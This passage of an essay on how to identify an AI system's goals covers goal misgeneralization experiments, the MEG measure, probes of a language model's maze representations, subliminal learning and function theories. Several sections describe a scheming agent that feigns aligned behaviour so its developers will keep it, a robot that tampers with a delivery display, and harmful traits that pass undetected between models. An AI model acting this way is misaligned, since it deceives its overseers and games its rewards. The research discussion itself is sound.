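Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created this ambiguity on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

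They then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralization", meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

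This behaviour fitted the goal of running to the right, but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

The system's internals suggested a different goal. The training method uses two networks, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent went through a wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. So the reward was for the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall and the actor moved right. Someone looking for an internal state that serves as a goal might easily pick the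 critic's estimate, but that estimate didn't control where this agent went.

In another test, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Their training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

Later work has confirmed the coin result and made it more precise. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than that it was trying to collect coins.

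Under Langosco and colleagues' original definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new situation and some goal explains its path better than a fixed routine would. They made the second condition mathematically exact. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never specified how low the reward has to be.

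Training can still produce the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish the candidate goals are rare. Suppose the lamp hangs away from the bay in one training run in a thousand. An agent that follows the lamp still earns 99.9 per cent of the available reward, so training that maximises average reward does little to change it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its largest "regret", the gap between the reward it earned in a situation and the most it could have earned there. The lamp-follower's regret is 0 in 999 runs and 1 in the remaining run, so training would concentrate on that run. This method is guaranteed to prevent the problem if training is idealised. Agents trained this way with current methods did better than under ordinary training but sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

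### Several motives that fit the same training

The "behavioral selection model" is a way of reasoning about which motives training is likely to give an AI system. It treats the system as a collection of tendencies, each pushing it towards certain actions in certain circumstances. A tendency gains influence when the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. The model is close to the selected-effects theory, but it is meant to predict what a system will pursue, not to define what its parts are for.

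To use the model, one draws a diagram of causes. For the parcel agent, movements cause deliveries, deliveries cause rewards, and rewards cause the tendencies behind those movements to have influence after training. Very different motives fit into this diagram equally well:

- The agent may want parcels in the bay, which is a cause of reward.
- It may want the reward itself, and deliver parcels to get it.
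- It may want something that it can only achieve after training. It then delivers parcels so that its developers will keep it and put it to work. AI safety researchers call such a system a schemer.
- It may have no overall aim, only a bundle of habits, such as heading for green in corridors and lowering the parcel under the lamp.

The parcel agent is surely too simple to be a schemer, but a more capable system with the same job might not be. Every version that delivers all its parcels in training earns the same reward.

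The intended motive might not even be among the best fits. Suppose the sensor that registers deliveries also counts parcels left just outside the bay. An agent that wanted the parcels inside would then spend extra time carrying them the last metre, and training would favour an agent that dropped them just outside.

A system's abilities matter too. Suppose a screen in the warehouse displays the number of deliveries, and there is a robot whose goal is for this number to be high. The robot will deliver parcels as long as that is its best way to raise the number. If it finds out how to change the display directly, it will stop delivering, and its reward will stop as well.

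When several motives fit equally well, other factors determine which one develops. Training may favour motives that take less of the network to encode. It may also favour motives that need less reasoning before each action, which would give habits an advantage over schemes. However, many long-term aims would lead to scheming, while only one motive is exactly what the developers intended. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise than the real objective or that turn up more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

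Nobody knows how to weigh these factors, and the order of events in training may also matter. For example, a robot that never happens to try dropping parcels early will never be rewarded for it. The model is therefore more useful for listing candidate goals than for choosing between them, and the training rewards can't settle the choice either.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts choices

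Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their formula compares the system with imaginary agents that pursue the proposed goal with different degrees of skill:

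MEG = max over β of E [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here a is the action that the real system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions open to it. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that its own behaviour produces. The term π_β(a | s) is the probability that an imaginary agent with skill β would take the same action. For a single decision it is

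π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected value of action a by the standard of the proposed goal, and the sum in the denominator covers all the available actions. An imaginary agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and agents with higher β choose the better action more reliably. Among all the policies that achieve a given average value, this one is the most random, or has "maximum entropy", so it builds in as few extra assumptions as possible. MEG is the amount by which the best of these imaginary agents beats random guessing at predicting the real one.

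Suppose the parcel agent comes to a junction with the bay on the left or the right, equally often, and turns towards the bay 90 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 for the bay and −1 for the other side. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also turns towards the bay with probability 0.9, which requires β to be ln 3, or about 1.10. With logarithms to base 2, so that the result is in bits, the score is

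0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.137 − 0.332 + 1 ≈ 0.53

An agent that always turned towards the bay would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0. An agent that turned *away* from the bay 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.53, because the measure detects any systematic relation to the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign in front of such scores to distinguish avoiding from seeking.

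Now suppose that the agent is really following the lamp, and turns towards it 90 per cent of the time wherever the bay is. Its scores for the two candidate goals depend on where the lamp hangs:

| Position of the lamp | Score for the bay | Score for the green light |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same side as the bay | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| On a side chosen at random | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always on the opposite side from the bay | 0.53, or −0.53 with the minus sign | 0.53 |

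The two goals get the same score when the lamp is always above the bay, as they did for persistence. When the lamp's position is random, the agent turns towards the bay 90 per cent of the time if the lamp is there and 10 per cent if it isn't. This averages 50 per cent, so knowing where the bay is doesn't help to predict the turn. In the last row, the lamp is always on the wrong side. This separates the goals physically, but their scores differ only if they include the sign.

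MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one, provided that the measure considers every possible way of valuing each. So if the parcel agent can affect its reward only by moving parcels, it will score at least as high for where the parcels are as for the reward, even if the reward is its only goal.

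The score also depends on which variables the investigator thinks to measure. A system whose actions involve no randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. If a system pursues something that nobody measures, its score may be misleadingly low. For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness. They also think that understanding a network's internal workings might one day reveal which variables its goals involve.

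### Reading a language model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a study from February 2026, combines tests of a model's behaviour with an attempt to examine its internals. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was shown whole grid mazes as text and had to reach a goal square in each, moving one step at a time. It attempted each of 300 mazes ten times. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls.

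On the smallest mazes, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

The model was less reliable when the maze contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in agents rewarded for opening chests. When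 there were twice as many keys as chests, those agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest. A system can apparently pursue the goal in its instructions while another goal left over from training still influences its behaviour.

The researchers trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. It got about 70 per cent of the squares right. It was poor at finding walls, but its estimate of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the maps the probe decoded. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures might therefore be sensible steps towards the goal, given the model's inaccurate representation of the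 maze.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is limited. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real maze, so the decoded maps predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real ones did. Some of the matches would also occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves often shorten the path. The researchers also tried to redirect the model by replacing its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed its moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. So the researchers could decode information about the goal with the probe, but nobody has shown that the particular states it read steer the model. On a systemic account, those states count as the model's goal only if they steer it.

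A probe also learns whatever labels researchers give it. If they trained one probe to find the bay and another to find the green light, using images in which the two always coincided, both probes would learn from identical examples. Their success wouldn't show which of the two the parcel agent represents. Researchers who look inside a system therefore also need cases in which the candidate goals differ.

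### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system. Several of their arguments adapt MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid.

If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. MEG is zero for both. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed at cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, moving at random is a perfect way to reach it. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole then depends on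 how we set up the model.

These cases show that some situations provide no evidence about a goal, but they don't show that there is no goal. A person in a silent room can either hear or not, even though nobody can test their hearing there. An experimenter can get evidence by putting some cheese in the grid, or by giving the mouse a way to escape the black hole, and seeing what it does. This is compatible with the view of MacDermott and colleagues, who treat a low score as a lack of evidence and not as evidence that a goal is absent.

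Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger, and it might not want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal and get a slightly different goal, and no finite series of tests will rule out every alternative.

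The best reply is that we choose the description, but that does not mean we choose the answer. The population of London depends on where we draw its boundary, but once we have drawn it, the number of people inside is a matter of fact. Similarly, we have to decide whether to ask about "the bay" or "the bay before noon", but the robot's behaviour can then show which description fits better. To find out whether a system has kept its goal, we need to use the same descriptions before and after the change. If an updated robot delivers everything to the bay except wet parcels, we can say without contradiction that it has kept its goal under a coarse description and changed it under a finer one.

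This reply doesn't show that every system has a single, precisely defined goal. Okasha had already warned against expecting one, and a developer rarely needs one. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to the view that such measures are useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

They are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head. On this point they agree with Millikan's reading of the frog. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train another network to identify each one's task from its raw weights, but it did no better than chance.

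That result is only weak evidence that goals have no recognisable form inside a network. Two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes lists of raw weights very hard to compare, and sorting data points is hardly pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with internal activity than Rajcic and Søgaard had with weights. They gave copies of a language model extra training on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every word fragment, and others on only one in each text, which was meant to resemble a rare reward. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, and it still could when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. But detecting how often feedback came is not the same as detecting whether a system has a goal or which goal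 it has.

### Tests that separate the candidates

In a simulated copy of the warehouse, developers can move things that always stayed together in training. Besides the bay and the light, they should consider a third candidate: the agent may simply go to a fixed spot on the floor, as the agent in the coin game might have done. The candidates predict different destinations:

| Change to the warehouse | If the agent seeks the bay | If it seeks green light | If it seeks a fixed spot |
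|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp moves to the charger | The bay | The charger | The bay |
| The bay and lamp move together to the far wall | The far wall | The far wall | The old place |
| The bay moves to the far wall but the lamp stays | The far wall | The old place | The old place |

The first two rows together separate all three, though no single row does. Developers would need many trials of both, with varied starting points and a baseline for how often a robot would reach each place by accident.

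However, a robot that goes to the charger could still have the bay as its goal. It may use the lamp as a landmark, as a sailor uses a lighthouse without wanting to reach it. Its behaviour on arrival is better evidence. If it finds no bay under the lamp and keeps searching with its parcel, the light was only a sign of where to go. If it puts the parcel down by the charger, light looks more like the goal.

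This only works if the robot has some other way to recognise a bay. If green light is its only clue, no test of its behaviour will show whether it is seeking the bay or the light. Fred Dretske discussed a similar case, ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Because the bacteria have no other way to detect oxygen, we could equally say that their magnets misled them about where it was or that they correctly followed the magnetic field. Dretske at one point concluded that a creature can represent the more distant thing, in this case the oxygen, only if it can learn new ways to detect it.

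Developers could then look for an internal state that seems to encode the robot's destination, change it, and see whether the robot goes somewhere else. If it does, that is stronger evidence that the state guides the robot than a probe's ability to read the destination from it. To test whether a more capable agent's goal is deliveries or reward, they could show it a button that registers a delivery when there has been none, and see whether it still carries the parcels.

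Even perfect results would leave one disagreement. Suppose the lamp is the robot's only clue to where the bay is, and the robot always puts its parcels down under it. On a dispositional account the robot's goal is the light, and Neander's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Someone who follows Millikan can accept all these results and still say that the robot is trying to reach the bay and failing. Both sides would predict the same location for the next parcel while disagreeing about whether the robot has gone wrong.

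Preventing the ambiguity is easier than resolving it afterwards. If the developers had hung the lamp in random places during even a few per cent of the training runs, the agent would sometimes have followed it and received no reward. The coin experiments suggest that the agent would then probably have learned to look for the bay itself.

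## Whether two systems that behave alike can differ in their goals

Moving the lamp can distinguish two candidate goals because they would lead the robot to different places. But no such test can distinguish two systems that move identically in every situation and differ only in how they came to do so. Those systems have the same goal on a dispositional account, but on an etiological account one of them may have no goal. Philosophers have debated this mostly through the Swampman thought experiment, but the same question applies to imitators like the parcel agent's, which are common.

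### A replica with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "swampman" moves into his house, seems to recognise his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson thought there was one. In the passage quoted at the start of Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996), he writes that his replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place", and he doubts that it has any thoughts.

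Davidson's own theory of thought relied on a person's history but not on natural selection. Selected-effects theorists must also address the swampman case, and Millikan and Neander accept that swampman's heart has no function and that none of its brain states represents anything. It seems to follow that swampman doesn't want to get home, even while it is walking there.

Critics find this too much to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the difficulty gets worse if conscious experience depends only on a creature's present physical state, as many philosophers believe. Swampman would then experience seeing red. But if something *seems* red to swampman, then swampman already has a state that is about something.

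The first of defenders' two main replies is that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, because in nature anything so well organised has a history of selection. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles an exact copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Dretske thought it would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, as we are tempted to, because nobody had designed it to measure anything.

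The other reply compares representation to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, gives this reply a more general basis. He thinks that members of a natural kind share many properties, and that the kind's essence is whatever explains why those properties go together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch flying insects. Similarly, he argues, systems that represent their surroundings have a lot in common because selection shaped them all to fit their behaviour to their circumstances, whereas Swampman resembles them only by luck.

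Papineau concedes that selection histories may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. He also concedes that his defence depends on swampmen being imaginary. If there were many of them, scientists could not have found that all systems with the outward signs of representation share a history of selection. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, denies that calling swampman fictitious answers the objection even in biology. The reply is weaker still for AI because engineers regularly make systems that imitate trained networks, even though a chance duplicate of one will never turn up.

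Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, improves the objection. Suppose one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both could use the same methods to explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well. If so, those explanations don't depend on a history of selection. The argument doesn't assume that swampman represents things, which Millikan's side disputes.

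The original parcel agent and its chance duplicate have the same weights, so every possible test, including an inspection of every weight, would give the same result for both. Knowing which one was trained therefore doesn't help predict where the robot will go next. But this doesn't settle whether the robot has made a mistake by going there.

### Butlin's imitator

Supervised learning could train a network to behave the same way as a reinforcement learner, using the action the reinforcement learner would take in each situation as a training example. Some people argue that reinforcement learning therefore can't be necessary for agency. Butlin accepts that this training would work but denies that the resulting network is an agent.

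The imitator has a history of learning and satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency. In a sense, it even makes each movement for the sake of what follows, because that is why the original makes it. But according to Butlin, it lacks a learning process that was itself sensitive to consequences. Its training compared each of its outputs with the original's output for the same camera image, and would have gone the same way if the recorded movements had led nowhere. The value of the movements affected only where the training data came from.

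The last step is the weak point. If deliveries had earned nothing, the original would have learned different movements, and the imitator would have copied those instead. So past deliveries indirectly help to explain what the imitator does. Selected-effects theorists often allow functions to be passed on by copying, and Papineau holds that inherited cultural traits can have functions. If a cook soaks kidney beans only because her mother did, her habit is plausibly *for* removing a toxin, even if she has never heard of the toxin.

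But removing the toxin isn't the cook's goal. If the beans were still poisonous after soaking, she would serve them anyway. Similarly, the imitator's movements may have the function of delivering parcels even though delivery isn't the imitator's goal. This seems the best way to defend Butlin's conclusion, though it isn't his own argument. It also makes the conclusion depend on what the imitator does when the copied movements stop working, which we can test.

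### Outside the copied data

The way the two networks learn gives reason to expect a difference there, though this is an inference. Suppose the imitator makes a wrong move once in every 100 moves and a delivery takes 50. The chance of a delivery without any wrong move is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61, so roughly four deliveries in ten include at least one. The original learned to recover from its mistakes because it made many of them early in training. A record of its finished performance would contain few mistakes and therefore few recoveries, so the imitator might have nothing to copy after a wrong turn.

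If the imitator then got stuck where the original would have found its way back, it would be less persistent, and a dispositional theorist could say, without appealing to history, that it pursues the bay less strongly or not at all. The imitator might also end up with a different goal. Suppose the original recognises the bay by its shape, but the lamp was lit above the bay throughout the record. The imitator could match every recorded movement by following the light.

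Developers can reduce these differences, for example by pushing the original off course while they record it. If the imitator eventually matched the original in every trial, dispositional theorists would say that both have the same goal, but Butlin would still say that only one of them has a goal. On his theory, differences in behaviour may be evidence of how a network learned, but they don't determine whether it is an agent.

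### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Imitation can also carry over things that don't appear in the record. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a love of owls, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that might refer to the trait. They used supervised fine-tuning on the remaining data to train a "student" from the same original model. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it tended to give the teacher's. They also found the effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

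van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with 10,000 filtered number lists for each student. They compared each student with a control that had learned from a teacher without the trait. Their results confirmed the effect and showed how uneven it is. In one model, the control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, and the student of a teacher with that preference did so in about 78 per cent. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. The number lists gave little away. A simple classifier that tried to tell a trait-bearing teacher's lists from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5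 is guessing.

The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised case. If the two share starting weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data can't move it away from the teacher, provided the step is small enough and distance is judged by the measure used to train the teacher.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift because it helps to predict those numbers, and the shift also makes the student favour cats. When the researchers reversed this part of the student's internal change, more than half of the cat-loving behaviour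 disappeared. The shift's effect on numbers differs between models, which would explain why a different model doesn't pick up the trait.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when training adjusted a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), not when it adjusted all the model's weights. The system prompt mattered too. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without one. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

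In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a love of owls down three chains of ten students, each trained on numbers generated by the model before it. On average, the first students mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of their answers and the last in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Two of the three teachers were chosen because many of their outputs passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

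Without the usual system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls either, so on those questions they behaved like the original model. Yet their internal activity was shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added the students' shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, even without the system prompt. Two systems can therefore behave alike in one setting and differ internally. Dispositional accounts can allow for this, because the students did behave differently with the prompt. But a test has to cover many settings before anyone can conclude that two systems behave alike.

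### A trait that nothing selected

The student's training gave it a stable tendency to name owls but never favoured that tendency for its effects. Naming owls is hardly a goal, but a harmful aim that spread in the same way would raise the same problem for selected-effects theorists.

If Blank and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the theory implies that the internal shift's function is to make the student's numbers more like the teacher's, because training kept the shift for that effect. Naming owls is a side effect, like the red colour of heart muscle. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this reading by reporting that a teacher's trait can raise a *different* trait in the student, sometimes by more than it raises the original one. This is easier to understand if the trait is a by-product than if it is inherited.

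The answer is more complicated if the teacher came to love owls through fine-tuning. That training kept the shift because it produced owl answers, and the student's shift descends from the teacher's. But selected-effects theorists can treat this case as Neander and Alex Rosenberg proposed treating vestigial organs, by dividing a trait's line of descent wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. An emu's wings descend from wings that were for flying, but selection for flight ended long ago, so flying is no longer their function. Selection for owl answers stopped when the first student began to train on numbers. The student's love of owls is therefore vestigial, and a student that lost it would not be malfunctioning.

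That answer is consistent, but a developer learns little from knowing whether a trait has a function. If the trait were a tendency to deceive users, it would be just as dangerous without one. A developer who looked only at what training had rewarded would find accurate number lists and no sign of the tendency.

### Copies, imitators and chance duplicates

Copying the weights file differs from both imitation and chance. Papineau points out that all copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same words because they come from one original. Copies of a trained network are alike for the same reason. Accounts of swampman usually specify that no machine copied Davidson, because copying would have given the replica a history.

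This raises a difficulty for Butlin. Neither a robot with copied weights nor the imitator has ever received a reward, and both move as they do because of the rewards the original received. He could reply that the copy contains the structure that learning from consequences built, whereas the imitator's training built a new structure that gives the same outputs. That difference is real, but subliminal learning suggests it can be a matter of degree, because a student that starts from the teacher's initial weights can rebuild part of the teacher's internal organisation just by imitating its outputs.

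The table shows whether the new system has the parcel agent's goal under each theory, assuming that all the weights are now frozen. Except for Butlin's verdict on the imitator, the entries are inferences from the theories.

| Theory | Copied weights | Imitator (variation 2) | Chance duplicate (variation 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin's theory | Yes | No, it has no goals | No, it has no goals |
| Selected effects, for functions only | Same functions | Arguably the same function, passed on by copying | No functions |
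| Cummins's theory, extended to goals | Yes | Only if an inner state sets the same destination | Yes |
| Deployment function | Same function if people use it for deliveries | Same function if people use it for deliveries | None until people use it |
| Organisational account | No, and nor does the frozen original | No | No |
| Dispositional account | Yes | Yes, if it tends towards the bay in the same range of conditions | Yes |

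The chance duplicate could later acquire a goal or a function. Butlin holds that swampman would not *immediately* be an agent, which allows that it could become one as it learns. If the developers let the duplicate keep learning from rewards, it would gradually acquire a goal, perhaps without making any new movements. Even with frozen weights, it might acquire a function if the owner tried several faulty chips and kept this one because it delivered parcels.

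### Where history makes a difference

Someone who knows a system's present workings well enough can predict its behaviour without knowing its history. People rarely know them that well, so training records are useful as evidence about the system's weights.

History matters more for deciding what counts as failure. Suppose someone moves the lamp to the charger, and both the original and the chance duplicate leave their parcels there. On Millikan's approach, the original has made a mistake but the duplicate has not, because the duplicate's habit, like Dretske's fuel gauge, has no history that sets a standard for it.

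But some judgements of failure don't need this kind of history. A robot with a broken wheel fails to reach its own destination, whatever its past. The owner can call both robots faulty because neither does what the owner wants. We need history only to say that a robot is steering for the wrong place by a standard independent of anyone's present wishes. Such a standard may not be worth enforcing. Papineau remarks that our knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but that would give us no reason to hit anyone.

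Experiments could settle much of the remaining dispute about imitators. Developers could block the robot's usual route, push it off course and look for an inner state that sets its destination. Papineau's view of kinds suggests a broader comparison, though he doesn't apply it to machines. If networks that learned from consequences reliably share abilities that imitators lack, such as recovering from errors and finding new routes, Butlin's distinction marks a real division between kinds of system. If good imitators have the same abilities, there is much less reason to deny them goals. No experiment could settle the case of the chance duplicate, because its weights are the same as the original's. People who disagree about it agree on everything the robot will do. They have to decide whether "goal" should describe only where a system is heading or also the standard its history sets for its behavior.

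## Whether a goal survives further training or long use

If an agent's history sets a standard for its behaviour, we need to know which part of the history counts, because training often continues after it has produced a goal. In the first of the five variations, the parcel agent learns to deliver to one bay, and its developers then move the reward to another, so its early and recent training favour different bays. Biologists face a similar problem with organs whose work has changed or stopped.

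### Organs that lose or change their function

Many kinds of cave animal have small eyes that work poorly. Like the emu's wings, these eyes are vestigial, but on a theory that counted any past selection, their function would still be seeing. In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths (1993) argues that every theory of function needs to separate vestiges from traits that still have their function, and that a vestige doesn't have to shrink. Some primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack, and the same movement later came to express anger. In humans, on Darwin's account, it only expresses anger, so it is a vestige relative to its first function but not its second. A useless trait can also survive intact because no mutation has damaged it.

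Sometimes a feature takes on a new use before selection has shaped it for that use. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, named such features "exaptations". In one of their examples, taken from Darwin, a young mammal's unfused skull bones help it through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have unfused skulls too, so the feature probably didn't evolve to make birth easier. Gould and Vrba reserve "function" for what selection built a feature to do, so they would call easier birth an "effect" of the unfused skull.

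One behaviour can combine old parts with new functions. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. Its wings look much like those of related species that don't fish this way, so Gould and Vrba regard the wing as an exaptation for shading. They regard the habit of spreading the wings, which seems to be inherited, as an adaptation for fishing.

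*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that a penguin's flipper is just a wing that selection has modified for swimming, and that a change of function needs no special term. That may be right for flippers, but with retrained networks it is useful to distinguish putting an old part to new use from reshaping it. Suppose pretraining preserved a part of a language model because it helped to predict text, and the part also happens to help the model follow instructions. In Gould and Vrba's terms, helping with instructions is only an effect until later training preserves or reshapes the part because of that help.

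### Counting only recent selection

To deal with vestiges, Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of 1994 says that a trait has a function only if performing it helps explain why selection kept the trait in the recent past. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999) gives two more reasons to count only recent selection. First, the original selection for a trait is often unknown and may suggest the wrong function. Bones, for example, may first have evolved to store phosphate. Second, biologists treat "what is it for?" and "how did it evolve?" as separate questions, and a theory that counted all past selection would blur them.

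Godfrey-Smith didn't say how long ago still counts as "recent". Griffiths, who defends a similar theory, uses an "evolutionarily significant" period, which is long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect a useless trait to have noticeably deteriorated. A trait becomes a vestige relative to a function when it has gone that long without helping its bearers by performing that function.

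Schwartz objects that selection may not have recently maintained even the most obviously useful traits. Selection can only favour a trait over an alternative. If no bird of some species has lately inherited worse feathers, selection has had nothing to remove, and the modern-history theory implies that the feathers are not for flying. Even if worse feathers appear, their owners may die of cold before they try to fly, and then selection has favoured the normal feathers for warmth. Biologists rarely have the data to rule out such possibilities. Schwartz concludes that, on the modern-history theory, they could almost never be confident that an organ is a heart.

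He proposes a "continuing usefulness" theory instead. An effect of a trait is its function if selection favoured the trait for that effect at some time, however long ago, and if the effect has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. Griffiths's own partial answer is to count selection that *would* have acted if mutations had arisen at the expected rate.

Developers are better placed than biologists here because they have training records. But alternatives can be scarce in training too, as a simplified version of the parcel agent shows.

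### Moving the reward, step by step

Suppose the agent makes just one choice, whether to take a parcel to bay A or bay B. Both bays have green lamps, so the light makes no difference. The agent picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a single adjustable weight. When θ is 0, the agent picks each bay half the time. A large positive θ makes A almost certain, and a large negative θ makes B almost certain. After its original training the agent picks A 95 per cent of the time, so θ is ln 19, or about 2.94.

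The developers now give a reward of 1 for each delivery to B and nothing for deliveries to A, so the average reward is 1 − p. To raise the average reward, a common kind of reinforcement learning changes each weight by the learning rate times the slope of the average reward with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), so with a learning rate of 1, each step lowers θ by p(1 − p).

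The first step lowers θ by only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, because the agent seldom visits B and so seldom finds the reward there. The steps grow as visits to B become more common, and reach 0.25 when p is 0.5. To estimate how long the change takes, we can treat the steps as one smooth movement. The time needed for each small change in θ is that change multiplied by 1 / (p(1 − p)), which works out as 2 + 2 cosh θ. Adding up these times from the starting value of θ down to 0 gives

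number of steps = 2θ + 2 sinh θ

where cosh θ is (e^θ + e^(−θ)) / 2 and sinh θ is (e^θ − e^(−θ)) / 2. For the starting value of ln 19, this is 5.89 + 18.95, or about 25 steps.

| Steps since the reward moved (approximate) | Share of parcels taken to A |
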